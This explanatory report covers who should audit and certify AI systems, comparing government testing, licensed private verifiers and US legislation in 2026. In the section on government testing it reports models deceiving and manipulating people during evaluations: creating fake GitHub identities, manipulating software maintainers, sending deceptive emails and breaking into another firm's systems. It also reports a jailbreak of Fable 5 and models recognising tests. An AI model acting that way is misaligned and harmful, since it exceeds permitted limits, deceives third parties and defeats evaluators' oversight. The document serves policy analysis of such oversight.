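# Who should audit and certify AI systems, and why governments are slow to set the standards

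## What an AI audit is and which roles have to be filled

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI company's claims, controls or systems against stated criteria, ending in a reported judgement. Other industries have long relied on similar checks. Accountants examine the books of listed companies, independent laboratories test children's products for the US market, and aviation authorities inspect new aircraft. AI has no settled equivalent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Hardly anyone in the policy debate now thinks these companies should remain the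 only judges of their own systems, but people disagree about who else should judge and whether governments can write the rules in time.

Loose use of terms makes the disagreement harder to follow. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) observes that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise.

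### Five terms and one example

Suppose an invented company, Osterley, is about to release a general-purpose chatbot and claims that the chatbot will not give useful help to anyone trying to build a biological weapon.

Somebody first has to write down what keeping that promise would mean. A *standard* is a written set of requirements or test methods. Osterley's might allow the model to usefully answer no more than two of 500 hostile requests written by biologists. This standard is outcome-based, because it fixes the result and leaves Osterley free to choose the method. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, illustrates the difference with water pipes. One rule might require a pipe to withstand a certain pressure, while another might require copper of a certain gauge. Carnahan and Phelps prefer the pressure rule where possible,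 since the copper rule would keep a manufacturer from using steel. They also warn that a standard can leave gaps. A standard for a coffee pot's cord, for example, gives no assurance about its heating element. Similarly, Osterley's standard would leave other languages untested if all 500 requests were in English.

An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Here it means sending the 500 requests and counting the useful answers. If the count is one, that result is evidence, but nobody has yet vouched for it.

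An *audit* checks how far a test result can be relied on. The auditor finds out whether the tested version is the one on sale, whether the safety filter ran the same way in the test as it does in the product, and whether anyone dropped awkward requests from the test set. The auditor then compares the evidence with the standard and reports a judgement. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish jointly, the requirements have to exist before the audit starts. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an effective outside audit must reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on.

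*Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that the model meets the standard. If Osterley issues the statement itself, it is called a supplier's declaration. Carnahan and Phelps say such declarations generally suit cases where failure would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where someone can pull bad products from the market. A model that helps with biological weapons fails the first condition. It also fails the last if Osterley has let people download it, because no one can recall the copies.

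*Accreditation*, one level higher, is a formal finding that the certifier or auditor is itself competent and impartial. ISO publishes many of the standards that companies hold certificates for, but it does not issue the certificates. Separate certification bodies do that, and accreditation bodies check them. AI evaluation mostly lacks accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues write that, as of late 2026, neither the criteria nor the institutions exist to accredit or certify AI evaluators.

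### First, second and third parties

Standards bodies classify checks by the checker's relationship to the product. In a first-party check, Osterley examines its own model. In a second-party check, the checker is someone with a user's interest in the model, such as a hospital that tests it before buying. In a third-party check, the checker is independent of Osterley and has no user's interest in the model.

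The firm that Osterley hires is hard to classify. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, its check is still first-party if the firm acts for Osterley and under its control, and third-party if the firm is independent. AI policy writers often use the same words differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls any contractor of the developer "second-party" and keeps "third-party" for organisations with no contract at all. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired firm an "external" auditor and uses "third-party" for regulators, journalists and nonprofits that the company has not hired. The same firm, doing the same work under the same contract, can therefore be called first-party, second-party, third-party or external.

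A company can announce a "third-party audit" without disclosing who paid for or controlled the work. It is safer to use "third-party" in its ISO/IEC sense and ask separately who paid. Bogen's more practical test of independence is whether the developer controls which systems the checker sees, which questions the checker may ask, and whether the findings are made public.

### Six jobs

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides any audit into three steps: developing the audit's methods and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging that evidence in a report. In Osterley's case, one group could write the 500 requests and set the limit of two, another could run them, and another could decide whether the result is good enough. Stein and colleagues also ask who audits the auditor. In practice, someone also has to pay for the work, and someone has to act on a bad result.

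Ordinary regulation already divides these jobs. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US Federal Communications Commission shares the work of regulating radio transmitters with private certification bodies. The commission sets the requirements and approves the certification bodies. Those bodies certify the devices, later recheck samples taken from suppliers or the market, and report to the commission every year.

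Here are four ways to fill the jobs for Osterley's release.

| Job | Osterley alone | A firm Osterley hires | A licensed verifier | A government agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Osterley | Osterley, perhaps with the firm | Government or a standards body | The agency or a standards body |
| Gather the evidence | Osterley's staff | The firm, within its contract | The verifier, within its licence | The agency's staff |
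| Judge the evidence | Osterley's managers | The firm | The verifier | The agency |
| Oversee the auditor | Osterley's board | A professional body, if there is one | The licensing authority | Legislature and courts |
| Pay | Osterley | Osterley | Osterley, directly or through a levy | Taxpayers or industry fees |
| Act on a bad result | Osterley | Osterley | Whoever the law names | The agency, if the law lets it |

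Now suppose the model usefully answers nine of the 500 requests, well over the limit.

If Osterley does everything itself, the people who find a problem know the model better than any outsider could and can start fixing it the same day. But they can also decide after the fact that nine is an acceptable number. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, judged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that internal evaluations were the more mature practice at the time but were unlikely to be enough, since people who assess their own work may be more forgiving.

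If Osterley hires a firm, someone outside the company sees the nine. But Osterley still chooses the firm, writes the contract and sets the timetable. The contract may let it keep the report private, so the public may learn nothing, though Osterley's managers can no longer claim they weren't told. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting what evaluators could see and demanding very short turnaround times.

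A licensed verifier checks Osterley's system against a limit that Osterley did not write, and risks losing its licence if it approves a system that violates the limit. This works only if the government has set a limit worth checking against. Even then, Osterley can look for the most lenient verifier if it may choose among several.

If an agency does the audit, Osterley can't choose who judges its system. The law determines whether Osterley still decides on release, because an agency may have the power to test a system but not to block it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have already tested models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers then fixed safety problems the institutes had found. An agency also needs skilled staff and deep access, which Stein and colleagues think the most dangerous tests justify.

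None of the four columns is right for every purpose, and most serious proposals mix them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that, in any mix, those who set the rules should not apply them, those who apply them should not police themselves, and those who pay should not control the result. They also treat an audit finding as evidence, which leaves regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what to do about it.

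### Auditing a company, a model or a deployed system

The jobs also depend on what is being audited. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the company and its processes, such as who at Osterley has the authority to delay a release or what staff must do after a serious incident. A model audit tests the model itself, as the 500 requests do. An application audit tests a product that someone has built on the model. The paper argues that the three audits give effective assurance only in combination.

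Researchers disagree about what auditors should examine most closely. Brundage and colleagues press for audits of whole companies. They argue that a good test score for one component can mislead people about the organisation around it, and that a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. An auditor who looked only at Osterley's public chatbot would miss a stolen copy, or a more powerful version that the company's own engineers use every day. Stein and colleagues also treat security as a separate audit, but they leave products out of their analysis.

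Kalkar and colleagues lean towards auditing the product. Their example is a single model that one organisation uses to screen job applicants and another uses to draft emails. Only the first use may warrant an independent check, because a wrong answer there can keep someone out of a job. Osterley's biological-weapons audit would not help a rejected applicant who suspects that the software marks down older people. To investigate that, an auditor needs the recruiter's records of which applicants the system ranked low and how often a human overruled it. The recruiter usually knows little about how Osterley trained the model, and Osterley usually doesn't have the recruiter's records. An audit of a hiring tool may therefore need both companies to cooperate.

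Audit findings also go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding tied to a particular version and use of a model, with a new review when the developer updates it. They cite an average of about two months between model releases at the leading labs, so a certificate issued in January may describe a model that has a successor by spring. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

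### How the argument took shape

Lawmakers called for AI audits before anyone had agreed on how to do one. In February 2024 Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said that qualified third parties should audit generative AI, and proposed a path to certify those auditors. He feared that without a clear baseline, companies would hire the cheapest auditor. Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* covered the speech along with an interview with Nicola Morini Bianzino, global chief technology officer of the accounting firm EY. Bianzino expected AI audits to resemble a bank's risk management more than a certifying mark, and added, "I don't know technically how we would do that."

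NTIA began collecting opinions in April 2023 and received more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations. It published its conclusions on March 27, 2024, in a report with Ellen Goodman as principal author. The report's chapter *Required Evaluations* (2024) records sharp disagreement over compulsory checks. The research group GovAI wanted the law to require third-party audits of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and their developers, both before and after release. The union federation AFL-CIO called voluntary evaluations insufficient. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted companies to assess themselves, and the trade group TechNet thought mandatory audits were premature. An association of corporate personnel chiefs pointed out that no mature, accepted standards existed for judging bias in hiring software. The US Chamber of Commerce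 said an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the Certification Working Group replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing the system. Among AI companies, NTIA cites Anthropic in support of compulsory red-teaming for foundation models, and OpenAI for the view that voluntary commitments should suffice on matters such as testing before release.

NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk models and systems "as needed", and conceded that much work remained on the standards. The same day, ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, published *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), in which the analyst Hodan Omaar argued that American businesses should be hiring AI engineers instead of auditors and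 lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster. Several US states have since passed laws on AI auditors or verifiers, but the objection about missing standards still largely holds.

The debate has produced five positions, each of which assigns the six jobs differently. Supporters of government testing want a public agency to gather and judge the evidence itself, at least where a failure could kill many people. Supporters of independent verification organisations want government to set the goals and license private bodies to check whether companies meet them. Brundage and colleagues want a profession of auditors, supervised by an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) emphasises the academics, journalists and nonprofits who have exposed faults in AI systems without a contract from the company. Much of the industry wants developers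 to write their own standards and choose their own auditors, arguing that developers know the systems best and can revise voluntary rules faster than legislatures can amend laws.

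## The case for government testing of AI systems

Supporters of government testing point to things only a state can do. A legislature can require a company to open its systems to inspectors, while a private auditor sees only what its contract allows. Officials can also hold security clearances, which matters for questions about weapons. Suppose again that Osterley's chatbot gives useful answers to nine of 500 requests about biological weapons. Someone has to decide whether those nine answers would help an attacker past a step where attackers usually fail, and governments classify much of what their own scientists know about such steps. An agency also has no client who might take the next contract elsewhere. And if officials approve a dangerous model, voters can punish the politicians who appointed them.

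The law determines how much of this holds in practice. Without a statute, officials have to ask for access much as a private firm would. If they keep their criteria secret, voters can't tell whether they did the job well. Both problems came up in Washington in 2026.

### When states do the checking themselves

Stein and colleagues looked for a pattern in nine existing auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings of securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

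They found that public bodies do more of the auditing when four things are high: the harm outsiders could suffer, the uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information auditors handle. They call this combination "criticality". Public bodies also do more of the auditing where a few firms dominate the market, probably because a slow agency can handle a small number of audits.

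The US government is much more involved in testing aircraft than radio devices. Verifying that an aircraft is safe takes site visits and trials in real conditions, and a failure can kill many people, so public bodies are heavily involved in writing the rules, collecting the evidence and judging it. A faulty radio device does much less harm, a laboratory can test it without extensive trials, and manufacturers produce far too many kinds for an agency to examine each one. The Federal Communications Commission therefore leaves the evidence to private certification bodies and supervises them.

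The comparison is limited as an argument because Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing but did not measure whether the audits work. They assume that a regime is effective when the auditor's characteristics fit the industry's risks. Their scoring is also rough. In the appendix they rate information about radio devices as highly sensitive because of export rules, but in the main argument they treat it as less sensitive.

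The biggest difficulty in using the study to justify government testing is placing AI on its scale, which requires first deciding how dangerous AI is. The scale runs from 1 to 3 and averages criticality with market concentration, scarcity of skills and public attention. Telecoms score 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while advanced AI gets a range from 1.7 to 2.86. At the bottom of that range, AI would score slightly below cybersecurity at defence contractors, and at the top it would score above nuclear cybersecurity.

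Stein and colleagues want public bodies to directly run model tests that concern critical risks such as national security, expose sensitive information, and need full ("white-box") or partial ("grey-box") access to a model's internal workings. They suggest a joint team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Private firms would handle governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmark tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Government would accredit those firms and penalise bad work. Stein and colleagues reason that governance and security auditors already have mature methods from other industries, and that most of this work would reveal little that could hurt the public if it leaked.

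Stein and colleagues also estimated how many people public bodies would need. They took the numbers of auditing staff at US regulators and scaled each number to an industry with $25 billion in revenue, their figure for the American generative AI market in 2024.

| Industry | Public auditing staff | Scaled to $25 billion | Regulator's access to company information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | On demand |
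| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | On demand |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | On demand |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | On suspicion |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 | On suspicion |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 | Limited |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | Limited |

They concluded from the top rows that a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditors if AI stays both risky and concentrated. They admit that revenue is a poor measure of how many auditors are needed. Aviation has about 29 public auditors per billion dollars of revenue. At that ratio, an extra $10 billion in chatbot subscriptions would call for nearly 300 more auditors even if no company released another model.

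For their other, more useful estimate, they asked 11 people at AI labs, regulators, universities and nonprofits what it takes to audit one model. The respondents said each of the four most demanding kinds of test would take 10 to 100 people for a month, assuming high risk. If five developers each released six models a year, this testing would require 100 to 1,000 full-time testers, so "hundreds" seems a fair guess.

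Government also has reason to go first, even if private auditors take over later. In aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity, officials with continuing access learned enough to write standard guidelines, and private auditors could then do some of the work. The companies that learn the most from inside access don't always share what they learn, and Stein and colleagues cite the oil companies' research on climate change as an example.

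### What British and American testers do now

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, informs governments about the risks of advanced AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, then turning to a custom algorithm when it refused. The institute has hired former OpenAI and Google staff, so a government can recruit people who know how these companies work. It also funds research elsewhere through its Alignment Project, a grant programme with outside partners that had reached £27 million in total funding by February 2026.

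The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST and formerly the US AI Safety Institute. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings with evaluators from across government, which a hired firm would struggle to offer.

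When these testers find a flaw, the developer decides what to do about it. Developers have made fixes after such tests, but NIST describes the improvements as voluntary. Some models also now show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, a problem for testers that no legal power would solve.

Government testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, during UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, manipulated volunteers who maintain software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards. It is now building network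 controls and real-time monitoring.

Private testers have made similar mistakes. Nolan also describes a security test of a Meta model in which a misconfiguration by Irregular, the company running the test, let the model reach the internet and break into another firm's systems. The July tests did at least expose behaviour that the researchers say they still don't fully understand.

### The June order and two restricted releases

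President Trump planned to sign a broad order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, 2026, but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on June 2.

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days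 before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this authorizes compulsory licensing or preclearance. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so Osterley's claim about biological weapons would fall outside it.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model, Mythos 5 for a small group of security partners and Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for everyone. Three days later the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everybody.

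The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case to show how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities and that the jailbreak exposed no special capability. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic, which made the result public.

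On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and public access returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience when two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied on June 26, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. On July 8, Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest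 model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that general release would follow the next day.

The government stopped Fable 5 with export controls and slowed GPT-5.6 with a request, and neither restriction relied on the June order. It could halt a finished product within hours, but the order gave it no legal right to examine one beforehand, which is nearly the opposite of what supporters of government testing want.

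### Licensing without published criteria

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the word "voluntary" was misleading from the start. *What Should Be Done*, Ball's June essay in Hyperdimensional, argues that the order had in effect created a licensing regime, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. This is one commentator's reading, and Ball has a link to OpenAI, whose model the government was then holding back. The essay says it does not represent the company's views, officially or unofficially.

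Ball accepts that the security fears are legitimate but worries about the harm done by acting on them this way. Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, so each week of delay is expensive. They also need experience with large numbers of real users to improve safeguards. Ball expects worse outcomes for a democracy if only a few powerful organisations may use the best models. Ball also predicted that officials would keep refusing every general release until they had a safety standard, but they let Fable 5 return before they had finished the framework. The complaint about criteria still holds, because nobody outside could see what test the model had passed.

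White House staff briefed companies on the framework on August 4, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants enforceable rules, objected: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors.

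Officials have good reason to keep some of this secret. Stein and colleagues warn that detailed findings about a model's weaknesses can show others how to misuse it, and that test material can end up in the data used to train later models, which would spoil the test. Those risks justify hiding the questions and some of the results, but they don't explain why the definition of a covered model or the composition of the review panel should be secret. The order classifies only the benchmarking process.

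Secrecy also affects competition. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, says the administration is not picking winners and losers. But Nolan reports that smaller developers worry customers will prefer "government-approved" models. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would spare their makers a review, but it would also exempt the Chinese releases that worry U.S. officials most.

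### Political pressure

An agency that answers to elected politicians can also come under pressure from them. Before the Fable 5 directive, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that Anthropic's chief executive had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and that the company was preparing to go public under the threat of another shutdown. A company in that position has good reason to please officials on matters unrelated to safety.

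There is no proof that the quarrel caused the directive. OpenAI had been cooperating with officials for some time and still had to delay its model, which fits the explanation that officials were worried about the model's capability. Pressure can also favour the companies, as the reported phone calls before May 21 suggest. Without published criteria, outsiders can't distinguish a security decision from a political one. The Institute for Law & AI argues in a commentary that even if the government's decision was justified, the government used powers that weren't designed for AI and gave the company no due process. The institute proposes legislation as the remedy.

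### Compulsory review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced one such bill, the American AI Security Act, in September 2026 and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access to each model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment, both before first release and after any substantial modification. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations.

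Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His point about capacity is stronger, because a government can grant clearances to outsiders, and Stein and colleagues expect it to do so for the most sensitive tests. Gottheimer responded to the charge that reviews would slow the industry in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, saying that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" and would help America win the race safely.

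The deadline partly addresses that objection. If the government doesn't finish a review in time, the developer may release the model, so companies would not face the open-ended wait that Ball feared. But if the agency had too few testers, models would be released without being examined. By Ball's account, CAISI spent much of the spring under a reported stop-work order.

Supporters of compulsory testing also disagree about which agency should do it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal, made by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, to put the Energy Department in charge of mandatory testing for any developer above a set level of computing power. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a civilian agency whose work people can see and question, and has argued that oversight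 should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

The choice of agency affects what gets tested. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that intelligence officials would focus on national security and neglect privacy and the reliability of information. Hatheway also doubts CAISI's independence, since it works through voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. A compulsory NSA review would depend less on companies' goodwill, but it would not help a job applicant who suspects that hiring software marks down older people. Supporters can reply that clearances and legal powers help most in testing for weapons and cyberattack risks. Hiring tools are more like radio devices, in that there are many of them and testing one rarely involves state secrets. Private checkers under public supervision might suit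 them better, by the reasoning of Stein and colleagues, who left such products out of their study.

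## The case for private verifiers licensed by government

Some people think government testing would be too slow or too thinly staffed. They propose that government decide how safe an AI system has to be, license private organisations to check that systems meet that standard, and withdraw the licence of any organisation whose checks prove unreliable. Investors would pay to develop the tests, and the verifiers would compete for the work.

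Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic call a system of private verifiers licensed by government a "regulatory market". They proposed it in a preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), developed it at greater length in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and published an updated version in 2026. Anthropic is one of the companies that such a market would regulate.

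Hadfield and Clark think existing AI rules fail in two ways. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn goals like "unbiased" or "robust" into requirements that anyone can test. Governments have mostly passed that job to standards bodies such as ISO. But under ISO's management standard for AI, a company writes its own AI policy, chooses its own objectives and documents its progress, so the technical detail is still up to the company. Handing over the job also creates a democratic deficit, because engineers whom voters can't remove end up settling contested questions. Hadfield and Clark see no harm in private experts writing safety rules for steam boilers, since everybody agrees that boilers shouldn't explode, but people disagree about what counts as discrimination in hiring.

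The technical problem is worse for some governments than for others. China's standards administration has set numerical limits for generative AI services. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that these rules look clear enough to follow, though nobody yet knows how they affect the systems' quality and cost.

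### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as their worked example, which fits Osterley's chatbot well. In it, the government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, and appoints an expert group to issue the licences. The group judges applicants against the broad principle that a pass from the company should justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks can't make a model useful to terrorists seeking certain toxins. Osterley must hire a licensed company, but it can choose which one and switch later.

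The company Osterley picks becomes its private regulator. It designs the 500 requests, or some better test, and decides what Osterley must fix. It can also fine Osterley if the government has authorised it to. Officials don't repeat this work, but they check whether the regulator's approach produces the result the law requires, and can suspend or revoke its licence if it doesn't.

Osterley will compare private regulators on cost and efficiency. In Hadfield and Clark's design, the licence should hold every regulator to the required level of public protection, so they do not compete on that.

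The main attraction of licensed private verifiers is that they could draw investment into AI testing. Hadfield and Clark argue that engineers in government lack the incentives to invent new testing methods, while safety engineers inside AI companies work towards goals their managers set. A compulsory market would give the company engineers a reason to leave and start testing firms. Supervision should also get easier, since an agency might watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies using AI in some field.

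Private regulators could also work across borders. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven of them checking facial-recognition systems. Three audit the training data, three analyze the outputs statistically, and one uses panels of people, like juries. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a vendor hires one whose licences cover the countries where it sells, so governments would not have to agree on a single technical rule.

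Much of this works less well for frontier models. A government can compare regulators by how often their clients' cars crash, but there is no similar record for biological attacks that haven't happened. The expert group therefore has to judge whether a test would have caught the danger, which takes nearly as much expertise as the testers have. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still have to recruit technical staff. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy & Technology, adds that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend remains "notoriously difficult".

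The small number of frontier developers is another problem. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could hardly sustain competing regulators. And if five developers hired five verifiers, officials would have as many firms to watch as before.

Hadfield and Clark also worry that governments will neglect their supervision of private regulators. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after inspectors had repeatedly reported that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate. Legislators could also overreact to a well-publicised accident by dictating methods to private regulators, and developers might then stop taking those regulators seriously.

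### Fathom's voluntary version

The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version that is voluntary for developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* groups it with Hadfield's proposal and Dean Ball's "private governance". Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names Hadfield and Clark's paper among its largest sources of inspiration. Andrew Freedman's *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations* used that title's term for the private bodies. Fathom, which Freedman now runs, has since renamed them independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

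In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government still sets an outcome-based standard and licenses competing verifiers, but AI companies opt in, in return for a trusted signal to customers and "legal clarity". Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, describes this legal clarity as partial protection from certain forms of liability. If someone sued Osterley over harm its chatbot caused, the certificate would help Osterley defend itself, and the statute would determine how much.

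Those benefits have to persuade developers to join, because this scheme doesn't compel them to as Hadfield and Clark's does. A developer that expects to fail the checks, or isn't afraid of lawsuits, can stay out, and its systems may be the ones that most need checking.

The two versions also differ on penalties. In a regulatory market, a private regulator that finds a moderate problem can fine Osterley and keep it as a client. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), points out that Fathom's verifier has no intermediate penalty. Its main sanction is to refuse the certificate, which cuts off its own income, so it is under pressure to overlook moderate problems. Fines don't entirely solve this, because Osterley could switch to a private regulator that fines less. Both versions therefore depend on the threat of losing the licence to keep the verifier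 honest.

Fathom tried out the process in a day-long role-playing exercise with the technical team at Transluce, described in *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)*. Specialists in fields from tort law to mental health worked through two cases, vulnerable computer code and material encouraging self-harm. The exercise was a rehearsal, so it can't show whether a paid verifier would resist pressure from a client. Fathom concedes in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the field of independent evaluators is still young and doesn't yet provide the trust infrastructure AI needs.

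### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill adopts the idea of licensed verifiers but makes them compulsory for the biggest developers. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it. The bill counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies.

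| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an outside auditor every year |
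| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The annual auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its own safety framework. If Osterley's framework promised tests in English only, and Osterley ran them, the auditor could report full compliance. The IVO, however, would have to decide whether testing only in English was good enough.

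The annual auditor must demonstrate competence but does not need a licence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. An IVO needs a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its application must describe its tests, its procedure for prescribing fixes, its staff's qualifications and its plan for keeping its methods current. The Under Secretary must also find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The developer chooses among the licensed IVOs.

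The standard is unusually open. Osterley must reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack.

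Suppose an IVO estimates a one-in-a-million chance each year that Osterley's chatbot helps someone kill a million people. The expected toll is one death a year, which a popular chatbot's benefits could easily outweigh. An IVO that gave extra weight to very large disasters might still refuse to verify the chatbot. The bill does not specify which method to use, although the Under Secretary could do so when approving IVOs' plans or setting minimum requirements for assessments. If the Under Secretary did not, a private firm would make the kind of value judgement that Hadfield and Clark wanted to reserve for government.

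#### What happens after a bad report

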